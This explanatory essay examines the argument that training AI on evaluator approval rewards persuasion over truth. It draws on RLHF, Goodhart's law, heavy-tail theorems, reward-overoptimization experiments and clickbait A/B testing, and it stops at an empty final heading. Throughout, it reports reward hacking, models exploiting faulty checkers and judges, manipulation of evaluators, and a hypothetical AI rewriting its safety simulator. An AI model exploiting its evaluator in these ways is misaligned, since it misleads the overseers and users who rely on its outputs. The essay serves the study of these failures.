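# The argument that training AI on overseers' approval rewards persuasion over truth

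## How training on approval could reward persuasion over truth

Developers often cannot write down exactly what makes an answer good, so they train AI systems on an evaluator's judgments instead. The evaluator, a person or another AI model, judges outputs, and training makes the kinds it approves of more common. An argument from AI safety research holds that this procedure rewards whatever convinces the evaluator, which often includes true answers but also includes some false ones. According to the argument, as optimization pressure increases, meaning that training searches harder for outputs that score well, the top-scoring outputs owe more to the evaluator's mistakes, and in the limit the system manipulates its evaluator.

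### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers need it because nobody can state precisely what people want from a model's outputs. Data about people's preferences serves as a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real goal.

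The textbook's online edition, the RLHF Book, describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored high.

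A statistical formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the comparisons into scores. It gives every answer a number r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If one answer's r is one point higher than another's, the formula predicts that it will win 73% of comparisons. With a three-point gap, it will win 95%. The formula has no term for truth, so if people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong one gets the higher r. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists other weaknesses of preferences: they drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choices are complex, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

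An AI model can also supply the comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes an early version that kept human comparisons for helpfulness but took those for harmlessness from a "feedback model". The rest of the training works as it does with human feedback, so a feedback model's mistakes affect the reward just as a person's would.

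Developers now also train on automatic checks, such as comparing a result with an answer key or running a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that this approach is the basis of most open reasoning models. But as developers extend it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, they resort to AI judges, which can judge poorly. Researchers in one reviewed study got AI judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

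### Persuasion without intent

An output can win an evaluator's approval by honest or dishonest means. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "persuasion" for any influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how the listener decides. Deception is manipulation that works by inducing a false belief, and they call it strategic when a system deceives selectively, where rewards or instructions favour it. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is blurred, since a one-sided choice of true facts could count as either.

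The argument about approval doesn't assume that the AI intends to deceive. If a misleading phrase raises the score, training makes the phrase more common, whether or not anything inside the system represents it as misleading. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) argues that in ordinary commerce, even if nobody sets out to build a persuasive system, training on naive customer feedback tends to produce one that tells people what they want to hear. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) raises a different worry, about AI systems that are trying hard to convince people of specific falsehoods. The argument about approval could hold even if such systems are unlikely.

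### The sentence-rating machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on catastrophic risk from AI, gave a short version of the argument in a comment on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), a blog post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky imagines a powerful AI that outputs English sentences. A human operator rates each sentence from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems. The operator may type hints about what they want, and the AI can use a webcam feed or an archive of the internet.

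Yudkowsky then assumes away the more familiar ways such a system could go wrong. The machine has no hidden goals, does not plan beyond the current round, and is not clever enough to seize the rating button within one round. It only chooses the next sentence to score as high as possible. He argues that the remaining fault lies in the ratings, because people can tell good arguments from bad ones only "up to a certain intensity of search".

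Yudkowsky's reason is evolutionary. Our ancestors gained by persuading one another, and also by thinking clearly while others tried to persuade them. He expects these pressures to have reached a balance, which left human judgment about as strong as it had to be against other humans. The machine has to search harder than human persuaders did, because it would have little use if its sentences rated no higher than a person's.

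This is suggestive evidence at best, and it can also support the opposite conclusion. Barnes uses much the same history to argue that people should be hard to manipulate, because those who resisted manipulation did better, so few easy tricks should still work. She adds that brief attempts at political persuasion seem to have small effects. The two views are compatible, since evolution may have made people robust against human-level persuasion but not against anything stronger. The evolutionary story doesn't show how strong persuasion would have to be to overcome that resistance.

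Yudkowsky thinks human reasoning is more than rhetoric. If arguments served only to sway people, he writes in the same thread, there would be no reason for the arguments that sway humans to be any use in building a spaceship. Approval tracks truth to a considerable degree, which is why training on it works at all and why a failure might appear only after a long run of success.

### Goodhart's law and the bell curves

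A measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes for the measure. This general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In his own version, which Yudkowsky quotes, a pattern observed in data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Yudkowsky gives the example of an early search engine that ranks web pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". At first this finds recipes, because nobody has a reason to repeat the word on unrelated pages. Once people rely on the engine, sellers of Viagra fill their pages with "omelet omelet omelet" and the ranking fails.

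He also gives a numerical example. Write the score of each item as

score = value + error,

where value is what one wants and error is the evaluator's mistake. Suppose that the two vary independently on bell curves centred on 0, with a variance of 1 for value and 10 for error. Value then accounts for one eleventh of the variance in scores, and with bell curves an item's expected value is that same fraction of its score. An item scoring 11 has an expected value of 1 and an expected error of 10. It is still better than the average item, whose value is 0, but far worse than it looks. There is even a 15% chance that it is worse than average.

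In this example, searching harder never makes the expected result worse. An item scoring 22 has an expected error of 20, but its expected value is 2, twice that of an item scoring 11. Error makes up ten elevenths of both scores. The example shows that high-scoring items can be expected to fall short of their scores, but not that they get worse as the search gets harder. That would happen only if the evaluator were less reliable in some places than in others, which Yudkowsky goes on to say one should expect.

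A small change to his numbers shows the effect. Suppose the error has a variance of 1 for 999 of every 1,000 outputs and a variance of 10 for the remaining one, which concerns a topic where the evaluator is easy to fool. Value has a variance of 1 for all outputs.

| Score | Share of outputs at this score that come from the error-prone topic | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.4 |
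| 6 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 8 | over 99% | 0.7 |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

Searching harder improves the outputs until the score reaches about 5. Beyond that, the search favors outputs on the topic where the evaluator is unreliable, and expected value falls by more than two thirds while the score keeps rising. Expected value then recovers slowly, but it may never recover if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme mistakes are far more common than under a bell curve.

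### The premises

Without the imaginary machine, the argument comes down to four premises.

1. Approval is an imperfect proxy for truth. Evaluators approve some false outputs and reject some true ones. (Empirical, and hardly in dispute.)
2. Some of these errors are systematic: certain features of an output mislead the evaluator again and again. (Empirical. The evidence is strong for AI judges; for people it will vary with the task.)
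3. Stronger search finds the systematic errors. (Partly mathematical, since selecting for a high score also selects for error. Whether a particular training run gets that far is empirical.)
4. In some region of questions, convincing falsehoods are easier to reach than convincing truths. (Empirical, and the least settled.)

If all four hold, then in that region more optimization pressure yields more convincing falsehoods.

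The argument depends largely on whether convincing falsehoods are easier to find than convincing truths. If the true answer to every question were also the most convincing one, a thorough enough search for convincing answers would find it, even if the evaluator were gullible. Falsehoods have an advantage because a question usually has many wrong answers, and the facts do not constrain how those answers sound. But an evaluator may reject a false answer that contradicts what they already know or can look up. Training on approval would therefore probably favor true answers in arithmetic when the evaluator has a calculator, and do so less reliably in advice whose results nobody checks.

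*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the claim that search finds the errors. It proves that some errors in a reward do no harm and that some help. If a system almost never produces a certain output at the start, overrating that output barely affects training. Underrating a mediocre output can speed up learning, because the system might otherwise settle on it. The proofs cover a single prompt and a model much simpler than a neural network. The guarantee for rare outputs also requires them to be exponentially rarer at the start as the training run gets longer, so a short run may never come across an error that a long one exploits.

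### Early replies

Zack M. Davis's dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players* includes the objection that neural networks learn well even when most of their training labels are wrong, so biased human ratings should reduce performance only a little. The premise about wrong labels is sound. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on clean examples mixed with randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a network still identified over 90% of handwritten digits correctly. With ten random labels for every clean one, another network got over 85% on a harder set of photographs. Because random errors don't consistently favor any one wrong answer, they roughly cancel out, leaving a small correct signal.

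Rolnick and colleagues state that their result depends on conditions about the labels. Wrong labels could depend on the class of an image but not on the image itself, and the correct label had to remain the most common. Performance suffered once the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. Yudkowsky's complaint about human raters concerns a different kind of error, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable" in a passage that a commenter quotes under Davis's dialogue. A system that learns to predict such ratings accurately learns the errors too. An image classifier also doesn't affect which pictures it gets labels for, whereas a system in reinforcement learning produces the outputs that the evaluator scores, so it can drift towards the ones the evaluator gets wrong.

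Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that had the right answers, and then introduced faults into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. A fault that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

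Faults that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64% when the checker passed any output containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% with a sound checker. The model had started writing imitation computer code with an arbitrary number as the result. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors without doing the task better. Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker can lead to collapse even if it passes very few wrong answers at first, so its initial error rate is a poor predictor of collapse.

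A planted keyword is very different from a persuasive argument, but faults that nobody planted have had similar effects. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the AI judge favored openings that sound like reasoning, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". They find that, in general, a system's ability to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also report that some models tolerate frequent errors much better than others. One model lost only about four points in mathematics when researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, but another collapsed at 30%.

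Part of the objection still holds. A participant in the online exchange *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* grants that a reward model will be wrong in places, and asks why those errors should do more than lose some value there. Sometimes they do no more than that, as the run that stalled at 64% suggests. Arithmetic experiments don't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that perfectly maximizing human ratings would kill the people giving them.

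Another reply is that developers don't need to search so hard. Ofer, a commenter on Ngo's post, raised the possibility that they could train a system to roughly human level, stop there, and run many copies. But Ofer added that performing at human level in the intended way may be a much narrower target than getting top ratings by breaking the operator. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about imitation, that building a Go program that beats a master is easier than building one that plays exactly like him. This objection weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because developers have other ways to limit the search, such as a penalty, mentioned by Shang and colleagues, for moving too far from the starting model. However, such limits also hold back the improvement that the training was for.

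A commenter called William_S proposed having the machine output only single steps of a mathematical proof, with a human rating each step without seeing the earlier ones. He would not expect reward hacking there, because proving a harder theorem takes more steps but not harder ones. He hoped that arguments on other subjects might also break into such steps, but said it was hard to know whether they would.

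Checking an argument step by step works best in mathematics, but even there it leaves gaps. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem. Models that score individual reasoning steps also have weaknesses. In one system trained against such a scorer, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers merely rephrased the system's responses. Outside mathematics, an argument can mislead through what it omits, and a judge who sees one true step at a time can't notice the omission.

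Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument but saw it as a reason to work on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He thought debate might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments than they otherwise could. He expected it to fail eventually too, but hoped it would work long enough to help researchers find an alignment method that scales further. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

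## When high scores come mostly from evaluator error

Developers who train on approval usually penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior, hoping that the evaluator's mistakes will stay small on outputs similar to those it has already rated. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty works under some conditions and can fail completely under others, depending largely on how common extreme mistakes are.

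### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The tail of a distribution describes how likely its extreme values are. On a standard bell curve, the chance of a value above 2 is about 2%, and the chance of a value above 10 is less than one in 10²². If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x², those chances are 25% and 1%. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c, however small. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the bell curve.

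Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. If the trained model produces output x with probability P(x), and the original model with probability Q(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The unit is the nat, and the result is zero if the two models behave identically. For scale, sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score amounts to a move of about 5.9 nats.

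Under a KL penalty, training maximizes

mean score − λ × KL,

where developers choose λ. A smaller λ loosens the penalty and lets the model move further. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still limited KL in this way in 2026.

### The two halves of the theorem

Kwa and colleagues write the score as value plus error, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The reassuring half of their result assumes that value and error are light-tailed and independent, and that value has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, loosening the penalty increases real value without bound.

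The reason is easiest to see when value and error both follow bell curves. A policy is a model's rule for choosing outputs, and the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score/λ). The score is value plus error, so this factor splits into exp(value/λ) × exp(error/λ). If value and error are independent, the first part shifts the distribution of value just as it would if there were no error. Error uses up much of the KL budget but doesn't stop value from rising. If value has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 10, a budget of 10 nats raises average value by about 1.3 points and average error by about 13.

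The other half concerns heavy tails. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true value is light-tailed, the reward of such policies can grow without limit while their KL shrinks to zero and their mean value ends up no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The term refers to optimization that doesn't improve true value despite an enormous score, and the outputs need not be dangerous.

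This half doesn't require value and error to be independent. It applies to language models because a model with the right probabilities for each next word can produce any distribution of complete texts.

### A worked example

Suppose the chance that an output scores above t is 1/t², for t above 1. The mean score is then 2, and one output in a trillion scores above one million. Now change the model so that it produces those outputs with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Each of them contributes at least a million points, so the mean score rises by at least about 1,000. The cost is

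KL ≈ 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The model now produces these outputs a billion times as often, but the logarithm of a billion is only about 20.7, and multiplying that by the outputs' small new probability gives 0.02. More extreme outputs require even less divergence. Moving a probability of one in a million onto outputs that score above a trillion raises the mean score by at least a million and adds 0.00004 nats of divergence.

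This cannot happen when scores follow a bell curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the mean score can then rise by at most σ × √(2 × KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For a KL of 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations.

The same bound shows, without any inspection of the outputs, that almost all the extra score in the heavy-tailed case is evaluator error. Suppose value follows a standard bell curve. If the model has moved by 0.02 nats, the distribution of value has moved by at most 0.02 nats, so mean value has risen by at most 0.2. Evaluator error accounts for the rest of the 1,000 or more extra points.

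### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, a training run that sampled a billion outputs would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing any that score above a million. Training would probably have to progress through less extreme outputs first, and whether it could then reach the extreme ones depends on how closely they resemble the less extreme ones.

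Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed λ, they think score and KL are more likely to both keep growing, which might allow value to grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust λ during training to hold KL near a fixed target. In their toy model, an AI can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the evaluator, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the score is large, making the exploits more extreme at the expense of ordinary quality works better than making them rarer. They consider this account plausible but do not prove it.

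The difference between light and heavy tails matters in a similar way if a developer does no training and keeps every output that scores above a threshold. The proofs for this procedure do require value and error to be independent. Suppose value follows a standard bell curve and error has the 1/t² tail. The outputs that score above 3 have a mean value of about 0.8, so selection helps at first. The mean falls to 0.2 at a threshold of 10 and to 0.02 at a threshold of 100, which is almost the same as with no selection. A score that high is much more likely to come from one huge error than from an exceptionally good output.

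### Errors that depend on value

Light tails are reassuring only if value and error are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say that they seem not to be in practice. In their counterexample, value follows a standard bell curve, and the evaluator makes errors only on outputs with a value between −1 and 1. Those errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 4 and average zero at every level of value, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that expected value approaches 0 as the score rises. The correct limit is 1, the top of the unreliable range, but the example still supports their argument, because expected value would have grown without limit if the errors were independent.

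Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more generally. Let value have variance a and error variance b, and let c be their covariance, which is negative if the evaluator tends to overrate bad outputs and underrate good ones. If both follow bell curves, the expected value of an output with a high score m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

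Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error, which makes this fraction positive. They call the result benign because value keeps rising, even though the score becomes less and less informative among the top outputs. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 10 and c is −2, value falls by one seventh of a point for every extra point of score. Optimization can therefore do harm even when extreme errors are very rare, if the evaluator is noisy and tends to favor worse answers. This condition is a statistical version of the premise that convincing falsehoods are easier to reach than convincing truths.

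Heavy-tailed errors can be worse when they depend on an output's value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that harm can be unlimited if extreme errors are more common for worse outputs, even when the average error is zero at every level of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which pursuing the score drives value to its minimum. In that case, value falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because extreme errors are then confined more tightly to the worst outputs.

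El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for how selective an overseer can safely be when independent errors follow a heavy-tailed power law such as 1/t². If score and value correlate at 0.9 across all outputs, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few evaluators could meet that standard, so the shape of the error's tail matters greatly in practice.

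### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the model Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous. Its scores on the chat model's texts and the Pythia-based model's scores on the random sequences looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed.

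Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an attack algorithm to search for inputs that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. The chat model was so unlikely to write this input that making it do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. In the worked example, a much smaller KL divergence was enough to gain at least 1,000 points.

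These results are good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models under ordinary use. They don't rule it out, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences and the search covered a tiny fraction of them. Kwa and colleagues still expect heavy tails elsewhere, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the world. Financial returns are one example, and capping a trading system's rewards would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

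More recent work suggests that the search for high scores can itself produce a heavy tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also trained a small language model to find token sequences that a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. Attacks of this kind can produce nonsense that still scores well. Under a KL penalty, very high scores became more common than a bell curve would predict. Scores from a second reward model, not used in the training, rose at first and then fell. The attacked model was given only the responses, without the prompts, so this is a harsher test than normal training. Still, it shows that measuring the tail before training may not reveal its shape afterwards.

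### What a heavy tail would mean for a human evaluator

A person who rates outputs from 1 to 100 cannot make heavy-tailed errors, because no rating can be wrong by more than 99 points. But RLHF usually turns people's comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores, which have no upper limit. An output that is 7 points ahead of another wins 99.9% of comparisons, and one that is 14 points ahead wins all but about one in a million. A heavy tail on this scale would mean that the evaluator is virtually certain to prefer a few rare outputs to almost any other.

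Outputs that score very high mostly because of evaluator error would be hard to detect with ordinary preference data. They would almost never appear in it, and comparisons record only which output won, so an output that wins every time could be ahead by 14 points or by 1,000. Both studies of tails measured reward models rather than people, so they don't show how heavy the tail of human error is.

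Heavy tails seem more plausible when people estimate consequences, such as the profit from a plan or the lives it would save, because these estimates can be wrong by a factor of a million. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post about the theorem, one participant considers an outcome whose utility people overestimate "by 10 trillion points" and concludes that developers should not train AI systems to maximize a fixed reward of this kind. Another replies that one can predict almost nothing without independence, and that real cases might be catastrophic, harmless or even beneficial. That objection is fair, since the theorem leaves open how value and error are related, which only evidence about particular evaluators can settle.

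A milder failure is also possible with a limited scale. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which each of three possible outputs is scored on a mixture of its true acceptability and an irrelevant feature.

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

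The score looks useful across ordinary outputs, since A scores higher than B and C rarely appears. Picking one output at random gives an average acceptability of 0.74, and sampling five and keeping the highest-scoring one raises it to 0.84. C scores only slightly higher than A, but with 100 samples it almost always appears and is chosen, so the average falls to 0.47.

### Scores that rise and then fall

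Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, served as the true evaluator. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and scored the results with the gold model.

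The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- Best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

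Larger proxies with more training data held up better under optimization. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance and only acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

Independent bell-curve errors cannot explain the fall, because they would let the gold score keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also favor an explanation in which error depends on value, since the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

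The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

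### Remedies and how far to optimize

One remedy is to replace KL with a measure that penalizes rare, extreme changes more heavily, such as Rényi divergence of order 2. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, whereas this divergence averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. In the worked example, the switch raises the penalty from 0.02 nats to about 13.8. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by raising a proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept their order but made the tails heavy. The gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but under Rényi penalties it usually rose and levelled off, and the same happened in the token attack. Their proof that the reward stays finite covers only tails thinner than any power law, so it would not cover the 1/t² example. The proof also limits how far the score can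 inflate but does not guarantee that the outputs are good.

Developers can also estimate how uncertain a reward model is, often by training several and comparing their scores, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends. This should help where the models disagree, but they may all have learned the same mistake from the ratings. Developers can instead collect new ratings during training. Retraining the reward model at regular intervals should raise the final gold score, according to Gao and colleagues' formula, as long as the formula still holds over the shorter periods between ratings.

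Aouad and colleagues asked how far one can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable score by only about 37%, even if every comparison is relevant to the question at hand. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget forgoes possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. The pattern held when they added enough random noise to flip a third of the labels.

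Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a starker conclusion about very capable systems that pursue a fixed reward for outcomes. They prove that under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. In their example, an AI runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. A competent enough system could earn that reward by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewriting the simulator. They also prove that limited optimization of a suitable proxy can still beat no optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The first proof assumes that optimizing an arbitrary goal usually ends badly, and that what people think of one kind of outcome is no guide to what they think of another. People's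 preferences are surely more regular than that, so the theorem probably overstates how much information is needed.

The gold-model experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so they measure how well a proxy predicts the evaluator but not how well the evaluator recognizes the truth. This limitation matters especially for persuasion. Gao and colleagues note that human labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. More data would not solve this problem, because a reward model learns people's consistent mistakes along with their sound judgments.

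## Headlines, advertisements and campaign emails chosen by testing

The gold-model experiments used an AI model in place of the human evaluator. Some evidence about people comes from publishers and political campaigns, which were choosing messages by measuring how people responded years before today's chatbots. They recorded whether people clicked on a headline, opened an email or said they would vote differently. People can do any of these things without checking whether the message is true.

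### How an A/B test works

An A/B test shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compares how the groups respond. Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to find large audiences for "stuff that matters", tested every article it published this way. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, released the records of 32,487 of its tests, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015 and involved about 538 million showings. A typical test went as follows:

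1. Writers and editors drafted headlines for an article, commonly 25 of them, and combined the most promising with images into "packages".
2. When somebody opened a page on the site, software picked one of the packages at random and displayed it.
3. The system counted how many of the people assigned to each package clicked on it.
4. Editors watched the counts, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and chose a package to use across the site.
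5. If they disliked the results, they wrote new packages and tested again.

Chance alone decides who sees which package, so a large difference in clicks must come from the packages themselves. Upworthy's software did not always randomize properly, and Matias and colleagues later found that this fault may have affected 7,004 of the tests, or 22%. They and the original researchers rechecked six published studies, and the Upworthy Research Archive reports that no finding changed materially.

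Upworthy's testing was weak optimization. Keeping the best of four random candidates shifts the distribution by about 0.6 nats, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Upworthy's editors also sometimes published a package that had not won its test.

### What readers clicked on

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues used the archive to find out whether negative words attract clicks. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analyzed 12,448 tests, which compared about four headlines each. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, and the average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word brought in about three more clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

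Two research teams separately reached almost identical results before they started working together, according to LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage*. They used the same data, so their agreement makes a mistake in the analysis less likely but doesn't show that readers of other sites behave the same way.

The competing headlines in each test belonged to the same story, so readers were responding to gloomier wording and not to worse news. This preference is a small systematic bias of the kind the argument about approval requires, but a bias towards gloom is different from a bias towards falsehood. Even after years of testing, Upworthy's headlines still contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

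Clickbait, the style that made Upworthy famous, works mainly by withholding information. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, four headlines advertised a story about a little girl's answers to questions about cartoon children. The winner, with a click rate of 1.10%, ended "But It Still Crushed Me" and mentioned neither the girl nor the cartoons. The last-place headline, at 0.66%, mentioned the cartoons and called her comments troubling. Readers have to click before they can find out whether a story is worth reading, so a headline that makes them curious gets clicks even if the story disappoints.

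### How platforms changed their measures

At its peak, Upworthy reached up to 85 million people a month, according to *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Many of them came through Facebook, which showed posts to more people if many users clicked on them. Yet when Facebook surveyed its users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. In response, Facebook announced in *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) that it would also consider how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, and how many of those who clicked went on to like or discuss the story.

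*The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) describes a quick return to Facebook as a measure of "regret". It dates the change to November 2013, months before the public announcement, and reports that Upworthy's business then collapsed, with only 20 million visitors in November 2014. Facebook may not have been the only cause, because Robertson and colleagues found that click rates in Upworthy's own tests fell as the site aged. They infer that its headlines worked best while the style was new, which would mean that readers had partly learned to resist it.

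Fortune (2016) describes further changes to Facebook's feed in 2015 and early 2016 that took reading time into account. In August 2016, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, conceded that publishers were still relying on clickbait. Facebook's staff had categorized tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. Software learned which phrases were typical of the offending headlines, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook demoted websites that consistently used such headlines. Like a reward model, this software predicted a human verdict from features of the text, and a publisher could presumably get around it with phrases it had not learned.

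Headlines can also get around Facebook's 2014 measures by appealing to readers' emotions and party loyalties, which *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* treats as a more politically relevant form of clickbait. A headline can make partisans angry without hiding what the story is about. Angry readers may well stay to read and comment, which those measures would have counted in the story's favor.

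YouTube went through a similar sequence. In 2011 its engineers set the recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. But users often moved on to another video before finishing the one they were watching, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. In March 2012 the company switched to maximizing watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to VideoNuze.

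In a blog post about the change, YouTube admitted that its old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Creators had already begun adapting to the new system, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, others by lengthening them to accumulate more minutes. YouTube warned that neither trick would reliably work, because it was optimizing for how much a video added to a person's whole viewing session.

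Both companies moved the measurement to after people had seen the content, when they could judge it better. This prevented the worst of the disappointment but did little to improve accuracy, because someone who happily watches a false documentary to the end adds as much watch time as someone who watches an accurate one.

### Fundraising emails

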